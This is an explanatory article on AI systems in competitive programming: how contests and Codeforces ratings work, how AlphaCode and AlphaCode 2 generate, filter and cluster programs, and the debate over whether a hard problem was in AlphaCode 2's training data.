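# AI in competitive programming, from AlphaCode to general reasoning models

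## What is a programming contest, and how is an AI system rated in one?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve well-defined problems within a time limit. The organisers publish a set of problems, contestants submit programs, and a server runs each program on test inputs that the contestants have not seen. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) dates the first such contests to the 1970s. By 2020, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main competition for university teams, drew almost 60,000 students from over 3,000 universities. Codeforces, a website that holds contests about once a week, had more than 500,000 active users.

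Programming contests suit AI research because a machine marks the answers, so nobody has to judge whether they are good. Contest sites also publish ratings for their users, so researchers can place an AI system on the same scale as people. Li and colleagues did this for DeepMind's system AlphaCode, which finished near the middle of the field in replayed Codeforces contests. Four years later, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reported an unofficial run on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly individual contest for secondary-school students. Their system scored 535.4 points out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

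### One problem from start to finish

The Codeforces problem "Backspace", which Li and colleagues print in full, is a fair example of what contestants have to solve. The program is given two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from the first letter to the last, but at any letter may press Backspace instead of typing it. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise.

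The statement is followed by a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, called the example tests. In these, "ababa" can be turned into "ba" but not "bb", and "aaa" cannot be turned into "aaaa". The statement also limits each input to 100,000 cases and 200,000 letters in all, and the program to two seconds of running time and 256 megabytes of memory.

The first part of the task is to read all this correctly, including one detail that is easy to miss. Pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter usually means losing two letters, the one left untyped and the one before it.

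The second part is to find a method that is fast enough for the problem's limits. Trying every combination of typing and Backspace is too slow, because a string of 40 letters already has about a trillion combinations and the limit is 100,000 letters. A fast method reads both strings from the right. No later Backspace can delete the last letter of s, so if the typist types that letter, it must match the last letter of t. If the two letters match, the method keeps the letter and moves one place left in both strings. If they differ, the typist must press Backspace instead of typing the letter, so the method moves two places left in s and stays at the same place in t. The answer is YES if the method reaches the end of t, and NO if it runs out of s first.

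Keeping every match is safe, even though a correct solution might have matched that letter of t further to the left in s. Skips come in twos, so the two possible places are an even number of letters apart. The typist can therefore keep the later letter and clear the ones before it in pairs, which leaves the same earlier letters of s for matching the rest of t. The method looks at each letter about once, so it takes about 200,000 steps at most and finishes well within two seconds.

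The contestant must then write the program without mistakes, and many solutions fail on a small detail even though the idea is right. AlphaCode's program for "Backspace" is about 25 lines of Python. It reverses both strings and removes letters from the front. When two letters differ, it removes two letters from s. If s has only one letter left, removing two would crash the program, so a separate branch handles that case.

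The server then runs the program on the hidden tests, which are larger and harder than the examples. Contestants learn whether their program passed, but not always why it failed. During a Codeforces round, they see only the results of a preliminary set of tests, called "pretests". Some problems have many correct outputs, so the organisers write a separate program to check the answers. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen Codeforces problems needed such a program.

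"Backspace" has a difficulty rating of 1500. Quan and colleagues explain that this means a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it the first time they see it. The hardest problems on the site are rated 3500.

### Four contests and their rules

Most results on AI systems come from four contests. The fourth is the World Tour Finals, held yearly by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. It has one division for exact algorithms and one for optimisation, which AtCoder calls heuristics.

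| Contest | Who competes | Scoring | Submissions and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces round | Individuals online, usually for about two hours | Points for each problem that passes all tests; quicker solutions earn more | Each failed attempt before a success costs points |
| IOI | Secondary-school students, individually, over two days | Six problems of 100 points each, divided into subtasks; the best result on each subtask counts | 50 submissions per problem, no penalty for failures |
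| ICPC World Finals | University teams of three sharing one computer for five hours | Number of problems solved in full (out of 12 in 2025) | 20 minutes of penalty time per failed attempt on a problem the team later solves; penalty time breaks ties |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Algorithm | About a dozen top programmers, onsite | Points for exact solutions | Failed attempts add penalty time |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Heuristic | About a dozen top programmers, onsite | Quality of the answers to a problem with no known best answer | Contestants can resubmit as they improve their programs |

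A subtask is the same problem with easier limits. If "Backspace" were an IOI problem, one subtask might limit strings to 20 letters, and a program that slowly tries all the combinations would earn that subtask's points. An ICPC team would get no credit for the same program.

Penalties for failed attempts matter when the contestant is an AI system that can generate thousands of programs. At the IOI, it can submit 50 attempts at each problem without penalty. In the ICPC finals, a team that solves a problem after 100 minutes and two failed attempts gets 140 minutes of penalty time, but penalty time only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems. On Codeforces, failed attempts and slowness both lower the score directly.

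Medals depend on rank. At the IOI, about the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, so the score needed for gold changes with the difficulty of the problems. It was about 360 points in 2024 and 438.3 in 2025, so a score of 400 would have won gold only in 2024. At the ICPC finals, the top four teams receive gold.

Codeforces sorts its rounds into four divisions by difficulty. Division 1 is the hardest and admits contestants with ratings of 1900 and above. Division 4 rounds count toward the ratings of contestants rated up to 1400. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2.

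### How a language model takes part

The AI systems in these contests are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Given a problem statement, the model writes a program piece by piece. It picks each piece partly at random, so a second run on the same statement gives a different program. Running the model many times to collect candidate programs is called sampling.

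Reinforcement learning is a further stage of training. The model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Contest problems come with such a check. Ficek and colleagues, for instance, gave a reward of 1 to a program that earned full credit and 0 to any other. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Thinking longer and generating more samples both use more computation after training, which researchers call test-time compute.

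A system that generates many candidate programs but can submit only a few has to select which ones to submit. Li and colleagues therefore measured AlphaCode by "10@k", the share of problems solved when the system generates k samples and may submit ten of them. "Pass@k" is the share solved if all k samples may be submitted. The difference between the two is the share of problems for which the system generated a correct program but did not select it.

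Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its rounds, so researchers usually test models on past rounds. In these simulated contests, they give the model the old problems, judge its programs, calculate the score it would have earned, and use that score to place it in the published standings. They prefer contests held after the model's training data ends, because the data may contain earlier problems or their solutions, a flaw known as contamination.

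A replay also needs a rule for how submission time affects the score. Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits within the first minute and loses no points for slowness. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the model, for each problem it solves, the median score of the humans who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. Both methods produce a rank, which must then be converted into a rating.

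### The rating formula

Codeforces ratings adapt the Elo system from chess to contests with thousands of players. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

P(A ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Equal ratings give 1/(1 + 1), an even chance. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the same odds. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (MikeMirzayanov, 2015), similarly puts the stronger player's chance at about 0.75 for a gap of 200 points and about 0.9 for 400. Without the "1 +" in the denominator, equal ratings would make A certain to win, and any lead would give a "probability" above 1.

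OpenAI estimated its model o3's rating at 2724, which is 731 points below an opponent rated 3455. Dividing that gap by 400 gives 1.83, and 10 to that power is about 67. The model would therefore finish ahead of that opponent with probability 1/(1 + 67), or about 1.5%.

Codeforces uses these pairwise chances to compute each contestant's expected place in a round. It adds up the probabilities that each other contestant finishes ahead of that contestant, then adds 1 because places start at 1. Before one round in 2015, the Belarusian champion Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist", had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another well-known contestant, Petr, had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

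After the round, Codeforces raises the ratings of contestants who beat their expected place and lowers the ratings of those who fell short. Points affect a contestant's rating only by determining her place. Suppose her expected place was 100th and she came 25th. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the two places, which is 50, finds the rating at which her expected place would have been 50th, and moves her rating halfway to it. It then makes small corrections to keep the ratings of the whole field from drifting upwards.

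### From a rank to a rating

Researchers rate an AI system in a replayed contest by finding the rating that best fits its rank among people whose ratings are known, because the system has no rating to update.

Suppose an AI system competes against four humans rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400, and finishes second, behind only the 2400-rated entrant. For any possible rating of the system, the formula gives the chance that it would lose to that entrant and the chance that it would beat each of the other three. Multiplying these four chances, as if the comparisons were separate games, gives the likelihood of the result at that rating.

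| Rating tried | Expected place | Likelihood of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3.00 | 17% |
| 2000 | 2.51 | 41% |
| 2200 | 2.03 | 56% |
| 2400 | 1.60 | 45% |
| 2600 | 1.27 | 23% |

A system rated 1800 would have been unlikely to beat the 2000-rated contestant, and one rated 2600 would have been unlikely to lose to the 2400-rated one. The likelihood of this result peaks at a rating of about 2215, where the system's expected place is exactly 2.

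The most likely rating is always the one at which the expected place equals the actual place. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the condition that the sum of the p_i equals the number of opponents actually beaten, where p_i is the probability of finishing ahead of opponent i. That sum is the expected number of opponents beaten, which determines the expected place.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* chooses the rating that maximises the likelihood of the results over a dozen contests, averaged so that larger contests don't count for more. OpenAI confirmed that the method recovers the known ratings of human contestants. Quan and colleagues calculate a rating for each contest separately, by solving an equation for the expected place, and then average the ratings. Their printed equation leaves out the extra 1 that Codeforces adds, which makes hardly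 any difference at rank 3,000 but a large one at rank 2.

A single contest gives only a rough estimate of a system's strength. Quan and colleagues found that the estimates for most models had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, and they needed 54 contests to reduce the uncertainty of the average to about 50 points. The method also has no best estimate for a system that finishes first. If the system in the toy contest had won, every higher rating would have made that result more likely. Ratings inferred this way are most reliable when many people finish above and below the system.

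### Why percentiles mislead

News reports often give an AI system's contest result as a percentile, the share of people it beats. A percentile is meaningful only if the reader knows which group of people it refers to, and these groups differ more than one would expect.

AlphaCode's average place in ten replayed contests was in the top 54.3% of entrants, slightly below the middle. Yet its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered any contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that the two figures differ because stronger contestants compete more often. Suppose a site has 50 strong users who enter every week and 50 weak ones who enter one week in five. A typical contest then has 50 strong entrants and 10 weak ones. Someone whose skill lies between the two groups is better than half of the users but only a sixth of the entrants.

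The percentile for a given rating also depends on the year. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 beat 72% of users in 2022, but about 61% in the table of user ratings that Quan and colleagues compiled in November 2024. OpenAI put its o1-preview model's slightly higher rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile, ten points below AlphaCode's 2022 figure. At lower ratings, even figures from about the same time disagree. OpenAI placed a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Quan and colleagues' table places it at the 31st.

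Part of the explanation is probably how Codeforces rates new accounts. They used to start at 1500. Under a later rule that MikeMirzayanov announced, a new account shows a rating of 0, although the site uses 1400 in its calculations, and the gap closes over the first six rounds. Someone who performs exactly as expected in a first contest will therefore show 500. Many people are now at the bottom of the published scale only because they are new, and including them in a count raises the percentile of everyone above them. In October 2015, before the change, only a tenth of the roughly 23,000 active users on Codeforces had ratings under 1200, compared with nearly three-fifths in the 2024 table.

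Codeforces also gives titles by rating. The last column shows the share of users below each threshold in November 2024, from Quan and colleagues.

| Title | Rating | Users below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | below 1200 | – |
| Pupil | 1200 | 59% |
| Specialist | 1400 | 77% |
| Expert | 1600 | 90% |
| Candidate Master | 1900 | 97% |
| Master | 2100 | between 98% and 99% |
| International Master | 2300 | over 99% |
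| Grandmaster | 2400 | over 99% |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 | over 99% |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 | over 99% |

Anyone rated above 4000 gets a further title named after them. Korotkevich was the first to pass 4000, in 2024, and MikeMirzayanov named the new rank "Tourist" after him. The thresholds have changed over the years. In 2015, a Master needed a rating of 2200 and a Legendary Grandmaster 2900.

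Percentiles are least informative at the top of the scale, where four of the ten titles in the table, from International Master upwards, lie wholly inside the top 1%. In the 2024 table, the median user has a rating of 1073, the 99th percentile is at 2157, and the best user is at 4009. The range from the median to the best covers 2,936 points, and a system that has reached the 99th percentile has crossed only 37% of it. Under the rating formula, a contestant rated 2157 would finish ahead of one rated 4009 about once in 43,000 contests. The top rating has fallen a little since then. In a 2026 Codeforces ranking, the leader, Benq, had a rating of 3792 and the tenth-placed user had 3376, which is still some 1,200 points above the 99th percentile in the 2024 table.

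## How did AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 solve contest problems?

Before 2022, language models could solve very few contest problems. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. Their best model, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview problems and none of the competition problems. The much larger GPT-3, which had no special training on such problems, solved 0.06% of the whole set.

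A few months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. Codex solved 0.02% of the APPS competition problems with one attempt per problem and 3.2% with 1,000 attempts. A contestant cannot submit 1,000 programs, but the researchers partly got around this limit by running the programs on the example tests and submitting the first one that passed. Submitting one program chosen this way solved more problems than submitting 100 without selection.

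Even these low figures were probably too high. Li and colleagues later checked 50 programs that had passed all the APPS tests and found that 60% were wrong.

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. It used the same two ideas, sampling and filtering, on a far larger scale. It generated up to a million programs for each problem and submitted at most ten.

### Training on code and on contest problems

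AlphaCode's language model has an encoder that reads the problem statement and a decoder that writes the program. DeepMind trained five versions, with between 300 million and 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It stopped training the largest version early because of limited computing resources.

The first stage, pre-training, used 715 GB of GitHub code from 86 million files in a dozen programming languages. About 41% of the code was C++. The decoder learned to continue each file from a random point. With 100,000 samples per problem, a one-billion-parameter model solved 21.5% of the validation problems, which DeepMind had kept out of training and used to tune the system. Without pre-training, it solved 10.5%. A model pre-trained on general text with some code mixed in solved 21.2%, although it was further behind the model pre-trained only on code when each generated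 only 1,000 samples per problem.

The second stage, fine-tuning, used contest problems. Li and colleagues built the CodeContests dataset for this stage, with 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for a final test. Training problems have about 900 human submissions on average, roughly a third of them correct.

DeepMind split AlphaCode's problems by date, so that everything in the training data was public before the first validation problem appeared. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tried one solution from each training problem on the validation problems. These solutions solved none of the validation problems under the split by date, but 4.1% under a random split, because contest sites sometimes reuse problems or post close variants.

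Good hidden tests were harder to get because Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset copied from the site lacks the large inputs that catch slow programs. Li and colleagues made more tests by changing existing inputs slightly, and kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs gave the same output for it. Among 50 accepted programs they checked by hand, the share of wrong ones fell from 62% to 4%, but 46% were still either wrong or too slow to pass on Codeforces.

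A later audit found that the tests also rejected correct programs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check whether the generated test inputs obeyed the limits in the problem statements, and only 67.1% did. It also ran 1.72 million human submissions on about 10,000 of the problems. On more than 4,000 of these, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, either because the inputs were invalid or because the problem had several right answers and the dataset accepted only one. Nearly all of these problems come from the training data, so the audit is weak evidence about the validation scores themselves. But solve rates on CodeContests are a rougher measure than results from the Codeforces judge.

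### Learning from many solutions, including wrong ones

Most of the human submissions in the fine-tuning data are wrong. DeepMind kept the wrong ones, but put a short header above each problem statement with the problem's difficulty rating, its topic tags (such as "greedy" or "data structures"), the programming language, and whether the submission was correct. The model could then learn from the wrong programs without treating them as correct. During a contest, DeepMind always set the header to specify a correct solution.

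The other difficulty is that a problem has many different correct programs. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to all of them, but AlphaCode needs to find only one. DeepMind therefore used a method called GOLD, which gives more weight to code that the model is already likely to write. Each training step follows the gradient

−Σ w(s) ∇ log P(s), where w(s) = max(√P(s), 0.05)

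Here s is a token (a short piece of code) in the human solution, and P(s) is the probability the model assigns it. If w(s) were always 1, this would be ordinary training. GOLD instead gives a token with probability 0.81 a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.1. The model therefore improves most on solutions it can already nearly write.

These methods and two smaller ones raised the one-billion-parameter model's solve rate with 100,000 samples from 15.2% to 21.5%.

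### Generating a million different programs

A million samples are useful only if they differ, so AlphaCode wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++, and filled in the header for each sample with random tags and a random difficulty rating between 800 and 3500. It used random values because Codeforces publishes the real ones only after the contest.

The tags change how the model approaches a problem. In "Gregor and Cryptography", the program is given a prime number P and must find two different numbers, from 2 up to P, that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A program can search for such a pair or simply output 2 and P − 1. P is odd, so dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing it by P − 1 does too. Out of about 2,000 samples with each tag, 9 solved the problem with "brute force" and 29 with "number theory".

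Varying random tags across samples helped the one-billion-parameter model about as much as giving it the true tags, which hint at the method. It solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared one random set.

### Choosing ten programs to submit

AlphaCode first runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail, which removes about 99% of them. In "Backspace", the problem described earlier, a single example can rule out many programs. In that example, the program must decide whether "ababa" can be turned into "bb", and the correct answer is NO. Any program that assumes pressing Backspace simply skips a letter will answer YES and be discarded.

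An average of 0.73% of the largest model's samples passed the example tests, or about 7,300 programs out of a million. The share varied greatly between problems, and no program passed on about 8% of the validation problems.

Thousands of programs are still far too many to submit, and many of them do the same thing in slightly different code, so AlphaCode groups them by behaviour. A second model, trained for this purpose, generates new test inputs from the problem statement. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, but AlphaCode only has to compare the programs' outputs with each other. It runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 inputs and puts programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten.

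Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest cluster worked best. The likely reason is that correct programs must produce the same outputs, while wrong programs can be wrong in many ways. As *UCoder* (2025) puts it, "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". Suppose 1,000 programs pass the example tests and 300 of them are correct. Those 300 form a single cluster. If the other 700 are split evenly among 50 different mistakes, each mistake produces a cluster of only 14, so the correct cluster is the largest even though most of the programs are wrong.

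More test inputs make it easier to tell programs apart. *CoSPlay* (2026) argues that the chance of a program matching any particular set of wrong answers falls exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if two programs with different mistakes have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each input, their chance of agreeing on 50 out of 50 inputs is about 1 in 70,000.

This reasoning fails when many programs contain the same mistake, because they then form a large cluster too. It is also weaker for problems with several right answers, which make up about a quarter of the validation set, since correct programs may give different outputs and end up in different clusters. And if the inputs are small, a slow program gives the same outputs as a fast one and joins its cluster.

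Submitting ten programs helps with the first of these cases, because the correct cluster only has to be one of the ten largest. A cluster that contains more than one eleventh of the programs is always among them, since it and ten others at least as large would add up to more than the total. Later systems have kept the method. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), for instance, adds a step before clustering to check that the model-written inputs are valid.

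### What more samples bought

The table gives the 10@k results (k samples, at most ten submissions) for the 41-billion-parameter model. The system may use the example tests, but not the hidden tests, to choose which programs to submit.

| Samples per problem (k) | Validation, filtering only | Validation, with clustering | Test set, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
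| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | – |

The solve rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further gain takes many more samples than the last. With clustering, each tenfold increase added about 4.4 percentage points on average. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples per problem added 5.2 points, while going from 100,000 to a million added only 2.4. Even at the average rate, solving half of the problems would take about 4 billion samples per problem.

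To solve a problem, the model must write at least one correct program, and the system must then choose it. Without filtering, extra samples hardly helped, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten random picks from a thousand. The solve rate kept rising with filtering and clustering, but Li and colleagues still found a large gap between the solve rate with ten submissions chosen from k samples (10@k) and the rate when a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct (pass@k).

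*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) later found the same pattern in other models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, counting a problem as solved if any sample was correct. Choosing the right answer was much harder in mathematics, where there are no example tests to run. When another model went from 100 to 10,000 samples on a set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when majority voting or a learned scoring model picked the answer, the share solved rose by at most about one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Example tests are therefore a large part of why AlphaCode's method worked.

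### Ten contests in December 2021

DeepMind then tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 participants held between 1 and 28 December 2021. It submitted AlphaCode's programs after the contests had ended. Codeforces judged them with its own hidden tests, so the gaps in CodeContests did not affect the result. AlphaCode combined samples from its models with 41 billion and 9 billion parameters.

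AlphaCode's average placing in the top 54.3% of entrants depends on an assumption about how fast it could run. Li and colleagues simulated 7,500 of Google's AI chips running throughout each contest to work out when AlphaCode would have been ready to submit. With enough hardware to submit everything at the start, its average place would have been in the top 48.4%, slightly better than the middle of the field. With much less hardware, so that it submitted everything at the end, it would have been in the top 77.2%.

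AlphaCode's ranking also varied from run to run. In one contest, it solved one problem within the ten-submission limit in each of three runs. In the first run, it solved the problem after 10 minutes and four failed attempts, placing it in the top 91.2%. In the second, it solved the same problem on its first attempt after 2 minutes, placing it in the top 47.2%. Many entrants solve the same few easy problems, so a small difference in penalties can move a contestant past thousands of people.

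Most of the problems AlphaCode solved were easy, with difficulty ratings between 800 and 1300. The hardest it solved within ten submissions was rated 1700. When Li and colleagues lifted the ten-submission limit, it also solved one rated 1800, after 91 failed attempts. Its average place improved to the top 48.8%, but it averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. One problem rated only 900 took 359 failed attempts. Codeforces allows this, but no human would compete this way.

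For problems with several right answers, Li and colleagues replaced the published example outputs with the ones that most human solutions gave. This gave AlphaCode an advantage over a live contestant because correct programs could pass the filter more easily. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

DeepMind estimated AlphaCode's rating of 1238 by calculating how its rating would have changed if it had entered the ten contests in order, then averaging the result over the three runs. DeepMind's version of the Codeforces formula came within 15 points of other participants' real ratings. The uncertainty in AlphaCode's rating is much larger than 15 points because the estimate uses only ten contests.

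Mirzayanov had been sceptical, because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm. In DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), he said the system had reached "the level of a promising new competitor".

### Did AlphaCode copy, and where did it fail?

The temporal split ruled out copying a whole solution to the same problem, but AlphaCode might still have assembled its solutions from long sections of old programs. Li and colleagues found the longest piece of text that each of 100 correct AlphaCode programs shared with the training data, and did the same for human programs. About 3% of human programs shared more than 600 characters with a program in CodeContests, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. The shared text was mostly routine code for reading the input.

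*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared 44 AlphaCode programs with nearly 32,000 human ones. Four were identical to a human program, all on problems rated 800, where there are few sensible ways to write a short solution. The others mixed fragments common in human code. On the largest inputs the researchers could construct, 8 of AlphaCode's 22 C++ programs ran for more than five seconds, while the most similar human programs all finished within 1.5 seconds. This is consistent with the many slow programs that had passed the CodeContests tests.

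An experiment with simpler problem statements suggests that AlphaCode had most trouble finding the idea behind a solution. In "Mocha and Math", a girl repeatedly combines numbers in a sequence using bitwise AND, an operation that keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. The program must find how small she can make the largest number, which is the bitwise AND of the whole sequence. The one-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program in 12% of samples. When Li and colleagues replaced the story with an instruction to compute the bitwise AND of all the numbers, this rose to 55%.

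The larger models did best on problems about bit operations, mathematics and sorting. They did worst on dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. With 10,000 samples, the largest model solved 33.8% of the bit-operation problems but 8.8% of the dynamic programming ones.

### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) described a successor to AlphaCode. AlphaCode 2 kept the sequence of sampling, filtering and clustering but used a different model. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, on contest problems instead of training a model from scratch for code.

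| | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Built for code, up to 41 billion parameters | Gemini Pro |
| Models that write programs | One or two | A family of fine-tuned versions |
| Contest problems for fine-tuning | About 13,000 | About 15,000, then a separate higher-quality set |
| Samples per problem | Up to a million, half Python and half C++ | Up to a million, all C++ |
| Samples that pass the example tests | Under 1% | About 5% |
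| Choice within a cluster | Random | Highest score from a scoring model |

Google DeepMind also got more varied samples by using a family of models. It fine-tuned Gemini Pro several times with different settings and divided the samples equally among the resulting models, since one might solve a problem that another could not.

The scoring model, a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro, reads a program and estimates how likely it is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. After filtering, about 50,000 programs per problem remained. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters of these programs and submitted the highest-scoring program from each. Scoring could help where clustering alone does not, for example by favoring a fast program over a slow one with the same outputs. OpenAI used a similar method of sampling, clustering and reranking for o1-ioi, the system it entered in the 2024 IOI.

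Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. With up to ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of them, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would have done better than 85% of the entrants in these contests on average, and AlphaCode better than 46%. In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 beat more than 99.5% of entrants. When a human specified extra properties for the filter, it beat more than 90% on average.

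### The outside reconstruction

The AlphaCode 2 technical report is a few pages long and does not name the 12 contests or give a rating. But the system had submitted its programs to Codeforces, where submissions are public. Horace He, a co-author of the APPS benchmark who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, identified the accounts and used their submissions to repeat the evaluation by hand.

The accounts had similar names, usually ending in an animal, and submitted to the same 12 contests at the same times. Chilli picked one complete run from October and recorded which problems it solved and after how many failed attempts. For each contest, Chilli calculated a score with time penalties and looked up the rating of human contestants who had done equally well. The average rating over 11 of the contests was 1630, which was rounded to about 1650 in the post. The run again solved 43% of the problems,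 so it was probably typical of the system that Google DeepMind described.

A rating of 1630 is about 400 points higher than AlphaCode's. The title of Expert requires a rating of 1600, and Candidate Master requires 1900. Google DeepMind had placed AlphaCode 2 between the two titles, so the reconstruction is consistent with the report but puts the system near the lower end of that range.

Two details make AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile result look less impressive. Eleven of the 12 contests were Division 2 rounds and the other was a combined round with Division 1, so many of Codeforces' strongest contestants were not in the comparison. Apart from one very hard problem, the only problems rated above 1600 that AlphaCode 2 solved had ratings of 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700.

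Speed also helped its rating. In one contest its result corresponded to a rating of 2196, but contestants with ratings as low as 1640 solved the same problems. In another, it solved three problems but incurred a large penalty, and its result corresponded to a rating of only 1104.

Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Google DeepMind ran its tests in October and November, but the latest contest it used was from June, and it skipped some rounds in between. Partway through one of the contests, the organisers announced that the results would not count for ratings, so many people probably stopped trying. The report does not explain the choice of contests, though none of this shows that Google DeepMind chose them to get a better result.

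The submissions also showed how much AlphaCode 2 depended on the example tests. Many of its wrong answers had passed them. In every run, it failed to solve one problem rated only 1200 despite many attempts, and Chilli suspected that the problem's examples were too weak for the filter to work.

### The dispute over problem 1810G

AlphaCode 2 solved problem 1810G, "The Maximum Prefix", which has a difficulty rating of 3200, and Google used the problem to demonstrate the system. This was strange because AlphaCode 2 usually failed on problems rated above 1600, and Chilli worried that the problem or its solution had been in the training data.

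There were reasons for suspicion. The contest had taken place months before the evaluation, and the organisers' solution had been online since then. AlphaCode 2's accounts had submitted several correct programs that looked nearly identical, and Codeforces users noted that their loops and variable names closely resembled those in the organisers' program. The programs people wrote during the contest varied much more.

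Rémi Leblond, who led the AlphaCode 2 team, replied that the system had never seen the problem, its solutions or its tutorial. The team had searched Gemini's pre-training data and found no copy, and the pre-trained model could neither recite the solution nor solve the problem. The fine-tuning data ended well before the contest. Leblond also said that AlphaCode 2 wrote correct programs for this problem at a rate several orders of magnitude lower than for problems in its training set.

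On this account, the submissions looked alike because they all came from one cluster, which the team kept resubmitting while debugging the system. AlphaCode 2 could solve the problem on its first submission because the example test was unusually thorough, so nearly any program that passed it would be correct. The solution was a short piece of dynamic programming, similar to standard exercises that were probably in the model's training data.

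The low success rate is the best evidence that the model had not memorised the solution, since a model that had should have written it often. The model could still have seen the solution once or twice among billions of documents. Leblond could not describe the pre-training data, so nobody outside Google could check the searches. Chilli took the results at face value for the rating estimate, but asked for a test in a live contest, where the problems would certainly be new.

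The dispute barely affects the overall result. Without problem 1810G, AlphaCode 2 would have solved about 32 of the 77 problems instead of 33, or 42% instead of 43%. The dispute matters much more for the claim that AI could solve problems at the level of the best human contestants in 2023, because 1810G was the only real evidence for it.

### How much came from the model, and how much from the search?

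Google DeepMind reported that AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. AlphaCode 2 solved about 25% of the problems with 100 samples and 43% with a million. The four tenfold increases in samples therefore added about 18 points, or an average of 4.5 points each. As a rough comparison, AlphaCode gained 4.4 points per tenfold increase on the validation set.

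Extra samples helped AlphaCode 2 about as much as they had helped AlphaCode, but AlphaCode 2 solved far more problems with the same number of samples. Replacing the model and improving its training had the same effect as generating 10,000 times as many programs. Brown and colleagues found a similar relationship between models of the same family. When they plotted the share of problems solved against the number of samples, the curves had much the same shape, but stronger models needed fewer samples to solve the same share.

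Gemini Pro accounts for only part of the gain, because AlphaCode 2 also had more fine-tuning data, a family of models and the scoring model. Google DeepMind did not publish tests that removed each change in turn, but other figures suggest that the new base model mattered a great deal. More than 95% of AlphaCode 2's programs compiled, compared with about 62% of the C++ programs from AlphaCode's 9-billion-parameter model. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's programs passed the example tests, several times AlphaCode's share, although the two systems were tested on different problems.

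Sampling can only find a solution if the model sometimes writes one. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, and none solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, drawing fewer samples from a larger model was nearly always better for these problems than drawing more from a smaller one.

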